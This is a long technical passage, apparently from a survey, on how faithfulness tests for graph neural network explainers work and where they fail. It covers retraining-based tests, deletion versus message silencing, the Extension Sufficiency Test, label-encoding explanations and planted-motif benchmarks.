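GInX-Eval takes the opposite approach and adapts the network to the damaged graphs. It first explains every graph in the dataset. It then deletes the top 10% of edges from each training and test graph, continues training the network on the damaged training graphs, and measures accuracy on the damaged test graphs. It repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on, starting each time from fresh deletions. The score for a removed fraction t is

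GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy after removing the top fraction t

A high score means the deleted edges carried information that the network could not recover from the rest. A second score, EdgeRank, gives more weight to early losses. An accuracy loss of 0.3 from the first 10% of edges contributes 0.3, while the same loss between 50% and 60% contributes 0.15. Once t exceeds the share of edges with non-zero importance under an explainer, further deletions are arbitrary, so comparisons are meaningful only below that point.

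Amara and colleagues tested the procedure on synthetic graphs whose class depends on whether they contain houses or grids. They compared a correct ranking of the edges with a random one and with an inverse ranking that puts the irrelevant edges first. Without retraining, accuracy fell under all three rankings, even when the deleted edges were irrelevant. With retraining, accuracy did not fall under the inverse ranking, but it fell sharply under the correct one after the first 10% of edges were removed. This is good evidence that retraining removes the effect of unfamiliar graphs.

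This test separates good explanations from poor ones less reliably. On every dataset except Benzene, random deletions did about as much damage as deletions that followed the correct ranking. Amara and colleagues explain that random deletions also remove some important edges, and that important edges often depend on one another. They conclude that several explainers, including Integrated Gradients and PGExplainer, do no better than random. This is a weaker criticism of those explainers on datasets where the correct ranking does not clearly beat random either.

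Retraining can also leak information, because the pattern of deletions may itself reveal the class. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for ROAR, the image method on which GInX-Eval builds. Suppose an explainer selects nitro groups in mutagenic molecules and ring bonds in harmless ones. After deletion, the retrained network could learn that a broken ring means "harmless". Accuracy would stay high, and the nitro groups would look unimportant. Setting edge weights to zero instead of deleting the edges leaves the network even more information to exploit. On MUTAG, with edges ranked correctly, zeroing the weights reduced accuracy by 10%, while deleting the edges reduced it by 28%.

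Retraining makes GInX-Eval slow. Retraining a GIN once took from 24 seconds on BA-2Motifs to 225 seconds on a dataset of handwritten digits. With ten levels and five random seeds, testing a single explainer on the digits takes about three hours. Amara and colleagues therefore recommend GInX-Eval for validating other tests, not for routine use.

Even a perfect GInX-Eval result would not show whether the original network used the deleted edges. Suppose every mutagenic molecule in a dataset contains both a nitro and an amino group, and the trained network uses only the nitro group. An explanation that returns the nitro group is then correct. But once that group is deleted, the retrained network can learn to use the amino group and recover full accuracy, so GInX-Eval would rate the nitro group as uninformative. That is true of the dataset, because the class can still be predicted without the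 group, but not of the network being explained.

### Fine-tuning once on random deletions

F-Fidelity combines retraining with small deletions. It fine-tunes a copy of the network on inputs with random elements deleted, up to a fraction β of each input. The deletions do not depend on any explanation, so they cannot leak an explainer's choices, and the same fine-tuned copy can be used to test every explainer.

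The test then uses robust fidelity, but caps deletions at a fraction β of the input's edges so that the copy is not tested on larger deletions than it was fine-tuned on. For a graph with 50 edges, an explanation of 20 edges and β = 0.1, deleting half of the explanation would remove ten edges, but the cap allows only five. The scores are based on labels, and both terms of each difference are computed with the copy.

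The cap can also help choose the size of an explanation. Suppose five of the 50 edges matter equally and the explainer ranks them first. If the explanation has five edges, the test deletes all five. If it has ten, deleting five at random removes only 2.5 important edges on average, so fidelity-plus falls. Zheng and colleagues prove that the score rises until the explanation reaches the size of the most important group and later declines. The proof assumes that elements fall into clear groups of equal importance and that the explainer ranks them by Shapley value. These assumptions may not hold for a real network.

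The main experiments covered images, time series and text, so the evidence for graphs is indirect. They added increasing amounts of noise to an explanation and checked whether each test ranked the resulting versions by noise level. For GradCAM explanations on one image dataset, a perfect fidelity-plus measure would have had a correlation of −1 with the noise level. The correlation was 0.81 for ordinary fidelity and 0.99 for ROAR, so both tended to give noisier explanations higher scores. It was 0.20 for robust fidelity and −0.60 for F-Fidelity. On text, ordinary fidelity was already almost perfect, because the language models still worked well with words missing.

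Zheng and colleagues recommend deleting random parts of the input at several rates and measuring the network's accuracy. This check takes little compute and can be run before choosing a repair. If accuracy stays high, ordinary fidelity is adequate and can be applied directly to the network. If accuracy drops sharply, a change in output after removing an explanation is hard to interpret.

Fine-tuning on random deletions favors a copy that relies on several redundant pieces of evidence, because any one of them may be missing. In the example with nitro and amino groups, the copy could learn to use both even though the original used only the nitro group. Deleting the nitro group would then change the original's prediction but not the copy's. Comparing the two networks' accuracy on intact graphs would not reveal this difference, since both could be perfect. It would be more useful to compare their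 edge gradients or occlusion scores on the same graphs. If the scores differ substantially, F-Fidelity's result applies to the copy and may not apply to the original.

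## Why removal tests disagree and what they fail to catch

Fidelity-plus, fidelity-minus and their repaired versions all depend on removing edges, which can be done in more than one way. The tester must also decide how much of the graph to remove and which change in the output to measure. Different choices can reverse the result for the same explanation. Some explanations that are unrelated to the prediction also pass most of the tests in use.

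### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

A tester can delete an edge and run the network on the smaller graph. The network then recomputes everything that depends on the graph's structure, including node degrees and attention coefficients. The tester can instead keep the edge and set its message to zero, which leaves the degrees and coefficients unchanged. Di Mauro and colleagues call these operations structural deletion and message-channel suppression, or deletion and silencing for short.

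In the original four-neighbour example, the network adds up its messages, so deleting a and b gives the same result as silencing them. If the network averages its messages instead, the score on the full graph is (3 + 3 − 4 + 0)/4 = 0.5. Deleting a and b leaves two messages, which average −4/2 = −2. Silencing them sets their messages to zero but keeps all four messages in the average, which becomes −4/4 = −1.

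| Graph | Score | Probability of "+" | Fidelity-plus of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| intact | 0.5 | 0.622 | |
| a and b deleted | −2 | 0.119 | 0.503 |
| a and b silenced | −1 | 0.269 | 0.354 |

Deleting an edge and silencing it can even lead to different conclusions about whether the edge matters at all. If v had three neighbours that each contributed +2, deleting one would leave the average at 2, while silencing one would lower it to 1.33.

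Di Mauro and colleagues prove that deletion and silencing agree for every graph and every set of edges if three conditions hold. In each layer, adding messages equal to zero must never change the aggregate, and the coefficient on a message must not depend on which other edges exist. The final readout must depend only on the node representations. Both versions start from the same node features, so they compute the same messages on the surviving edges in the first layer. Those messages keep their coefficients and the silenced ones add nothing, so every node ends the layer with the same representation in both versions. The same argument applies to each later layer.

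A GIN meets both conditions because it sums its messages with coefficients of 1. A mean fails the first condition because zeros still count in its denominator. GCNs and GATv2 fail the second. In the earlier GCN example, deleting one of v's four edges raised the coefficient on a remaining message from 0.316 to 0.354, whereas silencing that edge would leave the coefficient unchanged. In an attention layer with coefficients of 0.731 and 0.269, deleting the first neighbour raises the other's coefficient to 1, but silencing the first leaves it unchanged. In the first layer of such networks, the two operations differ only in their effect on the remaining messages.

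Di Mauro and colleagues measured how large the difference can be by trying every possible set of removals on a small irregular graph with untrained networks. The largest gap between the two scores was 0 for a GIN, 0.605 for a GCN and 0.715 for GATv2. For GraphSAGE, it was 0 with sum aggregation and 0.410 with mean aggregation, although both versions had the same weights.

The right operation depends on the question. Deleting a chemical bond from the graph shows what the network would predict if the bond did not exist, although the resulting molecule may be impossible. Silencing an edge tests whether the network used the information that crossed it, but can produce internal states that never occurred in training. Papers do not always make clear which operation they used. Feng and colleagues, for example, define their scores on a graph after "removing or masking" the selected elements.

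### How the choice affects explainers

Explainers also alter the network while they look for an explanation, so they involve the same choice between silencing edges and deleting them. PyTorch Geometric's version of GNNExplainer applies its mask after the layer has computed degrees or attention, which is a gradual form of silencing. A user who then tests the mask by deleting edges is scoring the explanation with a different operation from the one used to build it.

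Di Mauro and colleagues measured the effect of such mismatches on nine graph-classification datasets, four synthetic and five real. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained 40 networks, using ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers, and explained up to 50 test graphs per network. They ranked edges with Integrated Gradients in two ways. For one ranking, they scaled each edge before the network computed degrees or attention, which corresponds to deletion. For the other, they scaled the edge's message afterwards, which corresponds to silencing. They then scored each ranking under both deletion and silencing, using the area under the curve described earlier.

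For a GCN on Mutagenicity, the deletion-based ranking's area was 0.892 larger than the silencing-based ranking's when the test deleted edges, but 0.222 smaller when the test silenced them. The interaction is the sum of these two gaps, 1.114, and would be 0 if the choice of test did not affect the comparison.

The interaction was positive in 10 of the 11 usable combinations with a GCN or GATv2, and in those ten it was positive for every training seed. In nine of the 11, each ranking did better in the test that matched its construction. In the nine GIN combinations, which served as a control, the two tests differed by less than 0.00001, as the proof requires. Only three of the 11 combinations used GATv2, all with molecules, so the evidence for attention networks is narrower than for GCNs.

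The exception was a GCN on BA-2Motifs. Its interaction averaged −0.263 with an interval that included 0, and the estimate fell from +0.43 with two layers to −0.92 with four. The interaction became positive when the test used the predicted probability instead of the class's raw score, or when it treated the two directions of an edge as one unit instead of ranking and removing them separately.

GNNExplainer's scores also depended on the test. Di Mauro and colleagues scored the same PyTorch Geometric rankings with both silencing and deletion. On the raw class score, silencing gave a clearly larger area in five of the 11 combinations, and deletion did in two. On BA-2Motifs, silencing gave the larger area with the raw score but the smaller one with the probability. When they also trained masks with the deletion-based version, each kind of mask did better in its own test in only four combinations.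 They treat this part as exploratory because restarts of GNNExplainer on the same graph often gave weakly correlated rankings.

The choice of output to measure can also change the result of a comparison between explainers. Di Mauro and colleagues deleted equal numbers of edges chosen by GNNExplainer and SubgraphX. Deleting GNNExplainer's edges flipped more predictions in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, including a GCN on Mutagenicity, where the difference was 7.2 percentage points. But there was no clear difference in the raw class score for that combination. A fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with the operation, the output, the class and whether the two directions of an edge count separately. When either operation would suit the question, Di Mauro and colleagues recommend running both.

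### Why faithfulness scores are not interchangeable

Deletion and silencing are one instance of a more general problem. Azzolin and colleagues showed in 2025 that most faithfulness scores fit a single template. For sufficiency, it is

score = average of d( f(G), f(G′) ) over altered graphs G′ that contain the explanation

Here f is the network's output and d measures how much it changed. Necessity tests change the explanation and keep the rest of the graph. Ordinary fidelity-minus uses only one altered graph, the explanation alone, while robust fidelity-minus uses many graphs that keep most of the edges outside the explanation.

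These choices can turn a good score into a bad one even when the explanation and the network stay the same. One possible explanation in the original four-neighbour example is the edge from a. Removing everything else raises the probability of "+" from 0.881 to 0.953 and leaves the class unchanged, so a looks sufficient. Removing only b lowers the probability to 0.269 and flips the class, so a looks insufficient.

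Azzolin and colleagues prove that such a gap can be as large as the score's scale allows. Suppose an explanation has a perfect sufficiency score under one choice of altered graphs. If the model makes a completely different prediction for some other altered graph that contains the explanation, a test that uses only that graph gives the worst possible score. The proof requires little more than the existence of such a graph. Customers therefore learn very little from a faithfulness score if the bank or software vendor reporting it leaves out the settings behind it.

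The result also depends on how the test measures change. Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and an alteration changes them to 0.6, 0 and 0.4. The probability of the predicted class is unchanged, so fidelity is 0, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is infinite. Azzolin and colleagues suggest comparing whole distributions when the ranking of the classes matters, and the probability of the predicted class when only the top prediction does. Comparing labels is the loosest option. Proszewska and Siddharth warn that even with a fixed test, scores based on raw outputs are unreliable for comparing different networks, because those outputs have different scales.

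The practical evidence is weaker than the proof. Azzolin and colleagues scored the explanations of three networks with built-in explainers, LECI, GSAT and CIGA, on the synthetic dataset Motif2. When the test replaced the rest of each graph with material from another graph or removed random edges, LECI scored 81 out of 100 and GSAT 78. When it only removed random edges, LECI scored 82 and GSAT 84, reversing their order. These differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. Changing the test data had a bigger effect. CIGA came last with 65 on familiar graphs and first with 85 on graphs of a new kind. On a dataset of coloured digits, the ranking did not change.

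*Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark of post-hoc explainers on node and link prediction, reports a clear relationship between existing fidelity scores and two new scores of its own. This is consistent with the proof, which shows only that scores can disagree. Scores that agree on one set of networks and graphs may still disagree on another.

These scores can be named inconsistently even within a single paper. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) introduces Fidelity+ as the effect of removing important elements, then describes it as a measure of how well the important subgraph preserves the prediction.

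### Penalising irrelevant edges

Azzolin and colleagues also propose a necessity score, computed by deleting a fixed number of the explanation's edges at random. Unlike fidelity-plus and its robust version, it penalises irrelevant edges. In the four-neighbour example, deleting either edge from the explanation containing a and b lowers the probability by 0.612. If the explanation also contains d, the deleted edge is irrelevant a third of the time, so the average drop is 0.408.

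The number of edges deleted from an explanation must not grow with the explanation's size, since larger explanations would then lose more edges and the penalty would disappear. The number also shouldn't depend on the size of the individual graph. Suppose an explanation has two edges, only one of them relevant, and the test sets the number of deletions to 10% of the graph's edge count. In a graph with ten edges, the test deletes one edge from the explanation, which is the relevant one half the time. In a graph with 20 edges, it deletes both, so it always removes the relevant one. Azzolin and colleagues therefore set the number from the average graph size in the dataset.

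On Motif2, expanding GSAT's explanation from the top 30% of edges to the top 90% raised robust fidelity-plus slightly, from 18 to 21, but lowered the new score from 54 to 34.

No small explanation can be perfectly faithful to the most expressive GNNs, whichever score is used. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. In an injective network, which gives different outputs for different inputs, every edge and feature in the computation graph affects the output at least slightly. The only strictly faithful explanation is therefore the whole computation graph, which reveals nothing about what the network has learned. A useful explanation must leave out some small influences, so someone has to decide how large an influence must be to count.

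### Explanations that only encode the label

A more serious failure occurs when an explanation has no connection to the evidence behind a prediction. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studies this failure in self-explainable networks, where an extractor selects a subgraph and a classifier makes the prediction from that subgraph alone. The two parts train together, so they can develop the kind of code described earlier.

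Their main example is a dataset of graphs with red and blue nodes, in which the label says whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, neither connected to anything. These two nodes are the same in every graph, so they carry no information about the label. Yet the following network is always right:

1. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes. It returns the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise.
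2. The classifier predicts "more blue" when it receives the violet node and "not more blue" when it receives the green one.

The prediction depended on the red and blue nodes, which the explanation never shows, so a user would wrongly conclude that it depended on a green or violet node. The extractor and classifier could also swap the meanings of green and violet without losing accuracy.

Training does not discourage this arrangement. Azzolin and colleagues prove that it reaches the lowest possible loss in five published designs, provided that the extractor makes clear-cut selections and never returns an empty explanation. One of them, SMGNN, minimises the classification error plus penalties on the explanation's size and on undecided scores. With the code, the classifier makes no errors, no scores are undecided, and the explanation is a single node, the smallest allowed. An extractor that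 returned 12 blue nodes would incur 12 times the size penalty. A second theorem extends the result to larger patterns, which can differ between graphs. In four of the five designs, a smaller uninformative pattern can have a lower loss than the true explanation. In the fifth, CAL, the losses are equal.

Codes of this kind also appeared in ordinary training. An SMGNN classified handwritten digits, converted to graphs, with 86.8% accuracy, but its explanations highlighted background pixels. Another design, DIR, judged the sentiment of sentences with 82.5% accuracy, but its explanations often consisted of punctuation or words such as "and" and "by". Azzolin and colleagues had chosen settings that favoured small explanations, so these cases do not show how common the problem is under usual settings. GSAT did not fail in this way on the digits, as its explanations covered the digit itself along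 with some background.

### Auditing the tests

A provider that controls a network's training can also produce such explanations deliberately, for example to hide the use of a protected attribute, so an auditor needs tests that can recognise them. Azzolin and colleagues checked existing tests on accurate networks whose explanations they knew to be unrelated to the task. The explanations were green or violet nodes in the colour task, background pixels for digits, carbon or hydrogen atoms for mutagenic molecules, and a comma or full stop for sentences.

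For each explanation, the auditor could try up to 50 altered graphs. A sufficiency test rejected the explanation if any alteration outside the explanation changed the prediction or made it highly uncertain. A necessity test rejected the explanation if any alteration of it left the prediction unchanged. All the explanations were bad, so an ideal test would reject 100% of them. The table gives the range of rejection rates across three designs, GSAT, DIR and SMGNN. A dash means the explanations had no edges to remove.

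| Test | Colours | Digits | Molecules | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity-minus | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| Robust fidelity-minus | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| Swapping the rest of the graph | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
| Fidelity-plus | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
| Robust fidelity-plus | – | 61–75% | 61–65% | – |
| Deleting a fixed number of edges | – | 44–55% | 53–57% | – |
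| Randomising the relevance scores | 5–50% | 91–95% | 55–69% | 23–42% |
| EST | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

The lowest rates have simple causes. Robust fidelity-minus removes only edges, but the colour task depends on the number of nodes. The swap test replaces everything outside the explanation with the corresponding part of another graph from the same class. In the colour task, that graph has the same majority colour, so the prediction stays the same.

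Fidelity-plus has a different weakness. The classifier predicts the class from the green or violet node, so removing that node changes the output even though the node had no bearing on the extractor's decision. Combining sufficiency with necessity does not help with the green node. Given only the green node, the extractor finds no blue majority and returns the green node again, so the explanation looks sufficient. Without the green node, the classifier has no basis for a prediction and gives both classes a probability of 0.5, so the explanation also looks necessary.

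A test with a high rejection rate might also reject good explanations, so the rate alone is not enough to recommend it. Azzolin and colleagues checked this with networks designed so that their explanations contained all the relevant information. The swap test rejected 35–93% of these explanations, and randomising the relevance scores rejected 7–93%. EST rejected at most 7%. The two versions of fidelity-minus rejected close to 0%, except in one case each, where they rejected 22% and 15%.

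### What EST measures

EST, the Extension Sufficiency Test, is Azzolin and colleagues' own proposal. It starts from the explanation and adds back parts of the original graph in every possible combination:

EST(S) = the largest d( f(G), f(G′) ) over all graphs G′ that contain S and lie within G

A low value is good. The additions range from nothing, which gives ordinary fidelity-minus, to almost everything, which resembles the robust version. EST also takes the worst case instead of the average, so many harmless combinations do not obscure a rare but revealing one.

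In the four-neighbour example, neighbour a alone preserves the class, but a and c together give a probability of 0.269. The EST value for a is therefore 0.612, and an auditor would reject a as an explanation. EST thus detects that a is incomplete, while fidelity-minus does not. The explanation containing a and b passes EST even though it omits c, because no addition changes the class. The largest change in probability from any addition is 0.117.

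A real graph has too many combinations to try, so the published procedure samples them. For each of a set number of samples, it keeps each node that is outside the explanation with a probability of one half, then does the same for each remaining edge. In the colour task, random halves of a graph usually have the same majority colour as the whole, which helps explain why EST caught only about half of the bad explanations there. Raising the number of samples from 50 to 1,000 increased GSAT's rejection rate to about 65%.

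Sampling also makes EST vulnerable to distribution shift. An edge between two nodes outside the explanation remains only if sampling keeps both nodes and the edge, which happens one time in eight. Most test graphs are therefore much sparser than the originals, so EST may reject a good explanation. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider it worse to approve a misleading explanation than to reject a good one. The false-rejection rate of up to 7% comes from two datasets and could be higher for networks more sensitive to missing edges.

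EST does not detect redundant material in an explanation. An explanation that contains the entire graph always gets a perfect score because nothing remains to be added. GSAT returned almost the entire graph for the sentences, and EST rejected none of those explanations. A useful report therefore gives the size of the explanation alongside its EST value.

### What carries over to post-hoc explainers

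The theorem about codes does not apply directly to GNNExplainer or other explainers of a frozen network, because the network predicts without receiving the explanation. Necessity tests are therefore more useful for these explainers. Suppose an ordinary GNN counts colours, and an explainer wrongly returns the green node for a graph with more red than blue nodes. With only the green node, red and blue tie at zero, so the network still predicts "not more blue" and the explanation passes fidelity-minus. But deleting the green node from the full graph does not change the prediction, so the explanation fails fidelity-plus.

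The incompleteness that EST detects occurs in both kinds of network. In GraphMask's experiment with coloured stars, a single edge of colour x was sufficient. But adding back one edge of colour y would create a tie and change the answer, so EST would reject the explanation. EST needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so a user can apply it to any post-hoc explanation subgraph.

Agreement with human annotations is no substitute for such tests. Azzolin and colleagues added coloured patches to the digit graphs, with a different colour for each digit, and examined networks whose explanations showed only the digit, matching what a person would expect almost perfectly. Swapping the colours cut accuracy from about 100% to 0.1% for SMGNN and 3.4% for GSAT, so both networks relied heavily on patches that their explanations left out. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to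 Exploit It* (2026) nevertheless bases its main evaluation on annotations, partly because fidelity scores can favour redundant explanations. That objection to fidelity is sound, but agreement with annotations measures how plausible an explanation looks to people, which is not evidence that the network relied on it.

EST is also useful when an explainer has optimised the fidelity score that the tester reports. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) searches for the connected subgraph with the best weighted combination of interpretability and fidelity, where fidelity combines sufficiency and necessity. In the four-neighbour example, such a search would return a or b if it were limited to one edge and put all the weight on fidelity. The fidelity score would not show that adding c reverses the prediction. EST is a more independent check because the search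 did not select the subgraph for its behaviour under partial additions.

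## Testing against planted answers and reading the benchmarks

Annotators can be wrong about why a molecule is toxic. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a dataset in which they plant a small pattern, called a motif, in a larger graph and let it determine the labels. An explainer passes the test if it finds the motif. However, the network may base its predictions on something other than the motif, and most disputes about these tests concern that possibility.

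### Graphs with a planted motif

Ying and colleagues built four node-classification datasets to test GNNExplainer, and many later papers reused them. BA-Shapes starts with a random graph of 300 nodes from the Barabási–Albert (BA) model, which gives a few nodes many edges. Ying and colleagues attached 80 house-shaped groups of five nodes to random nodes in this graph, then added one random edge for every ten nodes as noise. The graph neural network has to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as part of the base graph. For a node in a house, the correct explanation is the house's six edges.

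BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs whose nodes have different feature distributions, which makes eight classes. Tree-Cycles attaches six-node cycles to a binary tree, and Tree-Grid attaches three-by-three grids. Ying and colleagues describe 80 cycles in Tree-Cycles, but *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* lists 871 nodes, which fits a 511-node tree with 60 cycles. The same paper introduced BA-2motifs for graph classification, in which half the graphs contain a house and the other half contain a five-node cycle.

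MUTAG has no planted motif, so its reference answer is based on carbon rings with an NH₂ or NO₂ group, which are known to be mutagenic. Ying and colleagues counted the ring as part of the answer and criticised other methods for missing it. A year later, the PGExplainer paper observed that rings occur in both classes, counted only the NH₂ and NO₂ groups, and criticised GNNExplainer for including the ring. Neither choice establishes whether the network's prediction depended on the ring. Harmless molecules have no answer when only the NH₂ and NO₂ groups count, so the PGExplainer paper scored only mutagenic ones.

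Both papers use the name MUTAG for the Mutagenicity dataset mentioned earlier. *GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) lists Mutagenicity with 4,337 molecules and uses the name MUTAG for a separate dataset of 188.

### Scoring edges as a classification task

Both papers treat the comparison as binary classification, with motif edges as positives, all other edges as negatives, and the mask values as scores. The PGExplainer paper reports AUC, which needs no threshold and is 0.5 for a random ranking.

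AUC can be high even when the top of the ranking is wrong. Suppose a graph has six house edges and 600 others, and an explainer ranks six wrong edges first, then the house edges, then the rest. It misorders 36 of the 3,600 pairs of a house edge and another edge, so its AUC is 0.99. With only 24 other edges, the same mistake would give an AUC of 0.75. This effect may have contributed to a result in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, where even the explainers with the highest plausibility on the infection task produced masks that looked little like the correct path.

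Checking only the top k edges avoids this problem but requires a value for k. Both papers set k to the size of the true motif, which a user with a real network would not know.

In 2019, Ying and colleagues reported that GNNExplainer was on average 17.1% more accurate than two baselines, and up to 43.0% more accurate on Tree-Grid. One baseline scored each edge by the gradient of the loss with respect to that edge. The other used the edge's average attention coefficient from a separately trained GAT, so that comparison involved two different networks. In 2020, PGExplainer improved on the best earlier AUC by up to 13.0% in node classification and 24.7% in graph classification.

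Later work has not confirmed a general advantage over gradients. He, Rafiey and colleagues describe plain gradient maps as a consistently strong baseline that often beats more sophisticated methods. In the MixupExplainer experiments, GNNExplainer did worse than chance on Tree-Grid, the dataset where its original gain was largest.

### When the network does not use the motif

Lukas Faber, Amin Moghaddam and Roger Wattenhofer made the main objection to these tests in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). If a network reaches its prediction without using the motif, a faithful explainer will not return the motif and will score lower even though it is correct. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* summarises several ways this and related errors can happen.

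One is the default prediction described earlier, which comes from a learned constant called the bias term. *DT+GNN* (2022) shows this with a GNN built from decision trees, whose rules a person can read. On a dataset of houses and cycles, the network learned to recognize only houses and treated cycles as "not houses", so its explanations were correct for houses but not for cycles.

The motif can also contain redundant evidence. In a binary tree, almost every node has one or three edges, whereas most nodes in an attached cycle have two. The DT+GNN network solved Tree-Cycles using these differences in degree, so it did not need to trace the whole cycle.

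Some motifs are also too easy to find. Every node of a house is within two steps of every other, so a method that ranks edges by their distance from the explained node will place the house near the top without using the trained network. Personalised PageRank, which scores nodes by how often a random walk from the explained node visits them, has a similar advantage, so a high score can be as misleading as a low one.

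Finally, the architecture may force the network to use other parts of the graph. For example, a GCN scales messages by node degree, so the edge that attaches a house to the base graph also affects messages inside the house.

Faber and colleagues proposed three datasets to avoid these problems: the infection task and the task with red and blue neighbours, both described earlier, and Community, which tests community detection. An accurate network has fewer shortcuts in the first two tasks, because it must find the nearest infected node or weigh both colours. *GraphFramEx* (2022), a benchmark that also surveys earlier evaluations, lists the Faber study as covering five explainers, with network accuracies from 81% to 100%. At the lower end of that range, some mismatches with the planted answer could still come from the network rather than the explainer.

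### A house has one more edge than a cycle

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found a shortcut in the BA-2motifs dataset. Every graph has 25 nodes, but the house motif has six edges and the cycle has five. Graphs with a house therefore have 26 edges and an average degree of 2.08, while graphs with a cycle have 25 edges and an average degree of exactly 2. A network can classify every graph correctly from the average degree alone. The same shortcut works on two other synthetic datasets, BA2grid and GridHouse.

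They trained a GIN, a plain graph convolution (GC) and a graph echo state network (GESN), which applies a layer with fixed random weights repeatedly and trains only the final classifier. All three reached 100% accuracy. Fontanesi and colleagues then scored explanations against two possible answers: the planted motif, and the nodes with more than three edges, which raise the average degree. They used Integrated Gradients and CAM, a method that splits the class score into one contribution per node. The AUCs for BA-2motifs were:

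| Network | Explainer | Planted motif | High-degree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | Integrated Gradients | 0.776 | 1.000 |
| GESN | CAM | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| GIN | Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.412 |
| GIN | CAM | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| GC | Integrated Gradients | 0.893 | 0.958 |
| GC | CAM | 0.843 | 0.965 |

On a benchmark that used only the planted motif, both explainers would appear to work less well on the GESN. Results against the second, high-degree answer suggest that the explainers correctly identified a different strategy. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that the GIN and GC used the motifs, but the GC results on this dataset fit the high-degree answer better. The argument is also partly circular, since it uses explainers to find out what a network does and then uses the result to judge explainers.

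In a graph with a cycle, adding one edge to the base graph would directly test whether a network relies on average degree. The extra edge raises the average degree to 2.08 without creating a house, so a network that relies on it should change its prediction.

GNNExplainer usually scored closer to a random explainer than to the other two methods. On BA2grid, for example, its scores ranged from 0.545 to 0.564. Fontanesi and colleagues left its explanations out of their further analysis. Their tests used node masks, so they did not directly evaluate GNNExplainer's edge masks.

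### What a planted answer can still show

A high score on these tests is stronger evidence than a low one. If an explainer finds the motif far more often than a ranking by distance does, the network very probably uses the motif, because the explainer has no other way to locate it. If the explainer misses the motif, the explainer may have failed, or the network may not use the motif. Rathee and colleagues make the same point about human annotations, where they consider the two causes impossible to separate.

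With synthetic graphs, four checks can separate them to some extent:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on new graphs. An inaccurate network has probably not learned the motif.
2. Delete one edge of the motif and see whether the prediction changes. For comparison, delete an edge elsewhere.
3. Keep the motif but change the base graph, including its number of edges. The prediction should stay the same.
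4. Score a random ranking and a ranking by distance as baselines.

The second check works poorly when the network needs only part of the motif, so it helps to delete several different parts. The check also fails for a class that the network predicts by default. A benchmark can then score only the predictions that pass, as the PGExplainer paper did for mutagenic molecules, though for a different reason.

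Another option is to create the dependence deliberately. Rathee and colleagues measure what they call correctness by adding artificial correlations to the training data and checking whether explainers reveal them. They warn that adding a correlation that changes a model's decisions is not always easy. The MixMotif experiment described earlier, which Zhao and colleagues also report, follows the same idea.

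More recent datasets use real molecules with known answers. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) defines tasks in which the rule behind each label is known, and reports limitations of existing explainers. Tortorella (2025) offers 15 molecular datasets with motifs that GNNs can learn, and a way to generate more than 2,000 others. Using learnable motifs removes cases where an architecture cannot recognise the motif, but a trained network may still have learned something else.

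### What the large benchmarks compare

Several teams have compared explainers on a larger scale. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, for instance, presents GraphXAI, a library with a generator called ShapeGGen that builds synthetic graphs with planted answers. The benchmarks differ in what they compare and how they score it:

| Benchmark | Scope | Basis of the scores | Main finding |
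|---|---|---|---|
| *GraphFramEx* | Node classification | Fidelity, with sufficiency and necessity combined | Personalised PageRank did best on synthetic data, and gradients on more complex graphs |
| BAGEL, by Rathee and colleagues | Nine explainers, four types of network | Faithfulness, sparsity, correctness and plausibility | Different tasks need different tests |
| *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* | Ten explainers, eight architectures | Plausibility and fidelity | GINs are much harder to explain than GCNs |
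| GraphXAI | Synthetic and real graphs | Accuracy against known answers, faithfulness, stability and fairness | Gradient methods do well on faithfulness |
| GNNX-Bench, by Kosan and colleagues | Seven factual and four counterfactual explainers | Sufficiency, necessity, size and retraining | No method is best on every dataset |

PageRank's high scores in GraphFramEx illustrate the problem with easy motifs. PageRank never uses the GNN, so the scores reflect the synthetic graphs rather than an ability to explain GNNs.

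Kosan and colleagues plot the share of graphs whose predicted class stays the same against the number of edges kept. RCExplainer, which learns the boundaries between a network's decision regions, did very well on MUTAG but poorly on IMDB-B (actor networks) and Graph-SST2 (sentences). GNNExplainer's results also varied between datasets, but they recommend one of these two methods. They explain that GNNExplainer has an advantage because it optimises sufficiency directly and trains on the graph it explains. The recommendation therefore suits a user who wants a small sufficient subgraph, but it is not independent evidence of faithfulness.

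Another measure is the accuracy of the network after retraining on the explanations alone, divided by its original accuracy. If the original network is 80% accurate and the retrained one 72%, the score is 0.9. A high score means the explanations contain enough information to predict the label. As with GInX-Eval, it does not show that the original network used that information.

Kosan and colleagues also test whether counterfactual explainers propose feasible changes. The methods often proposed changes that broke domain rules, such as edits that produced invalid molecules.

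### Two million explanations without planted answers

*Measuring What Matters* (July 2026) uses no planted answers. It compares eight explainers on ten tasks, using about two million explanations. The tasks are node-level and edge-level predictions on five datasets, and the networks are two-layer GCNs and GATs.

Its main score for faithfulness, pertinence, compares an explainer's ranking of edges with random rankings. The test deletes edges in the explainer's order until the predicted class changes or 100 edges have been deleted. Pertinence is the share of steps at which the output has fallen further than under a random order, with ties counted against the explainer. A second score, effective compactness, is the number of deletions needed to change the prediction. For node features, both scores are computed by replacing values with those of a reference node instead of deleting them.

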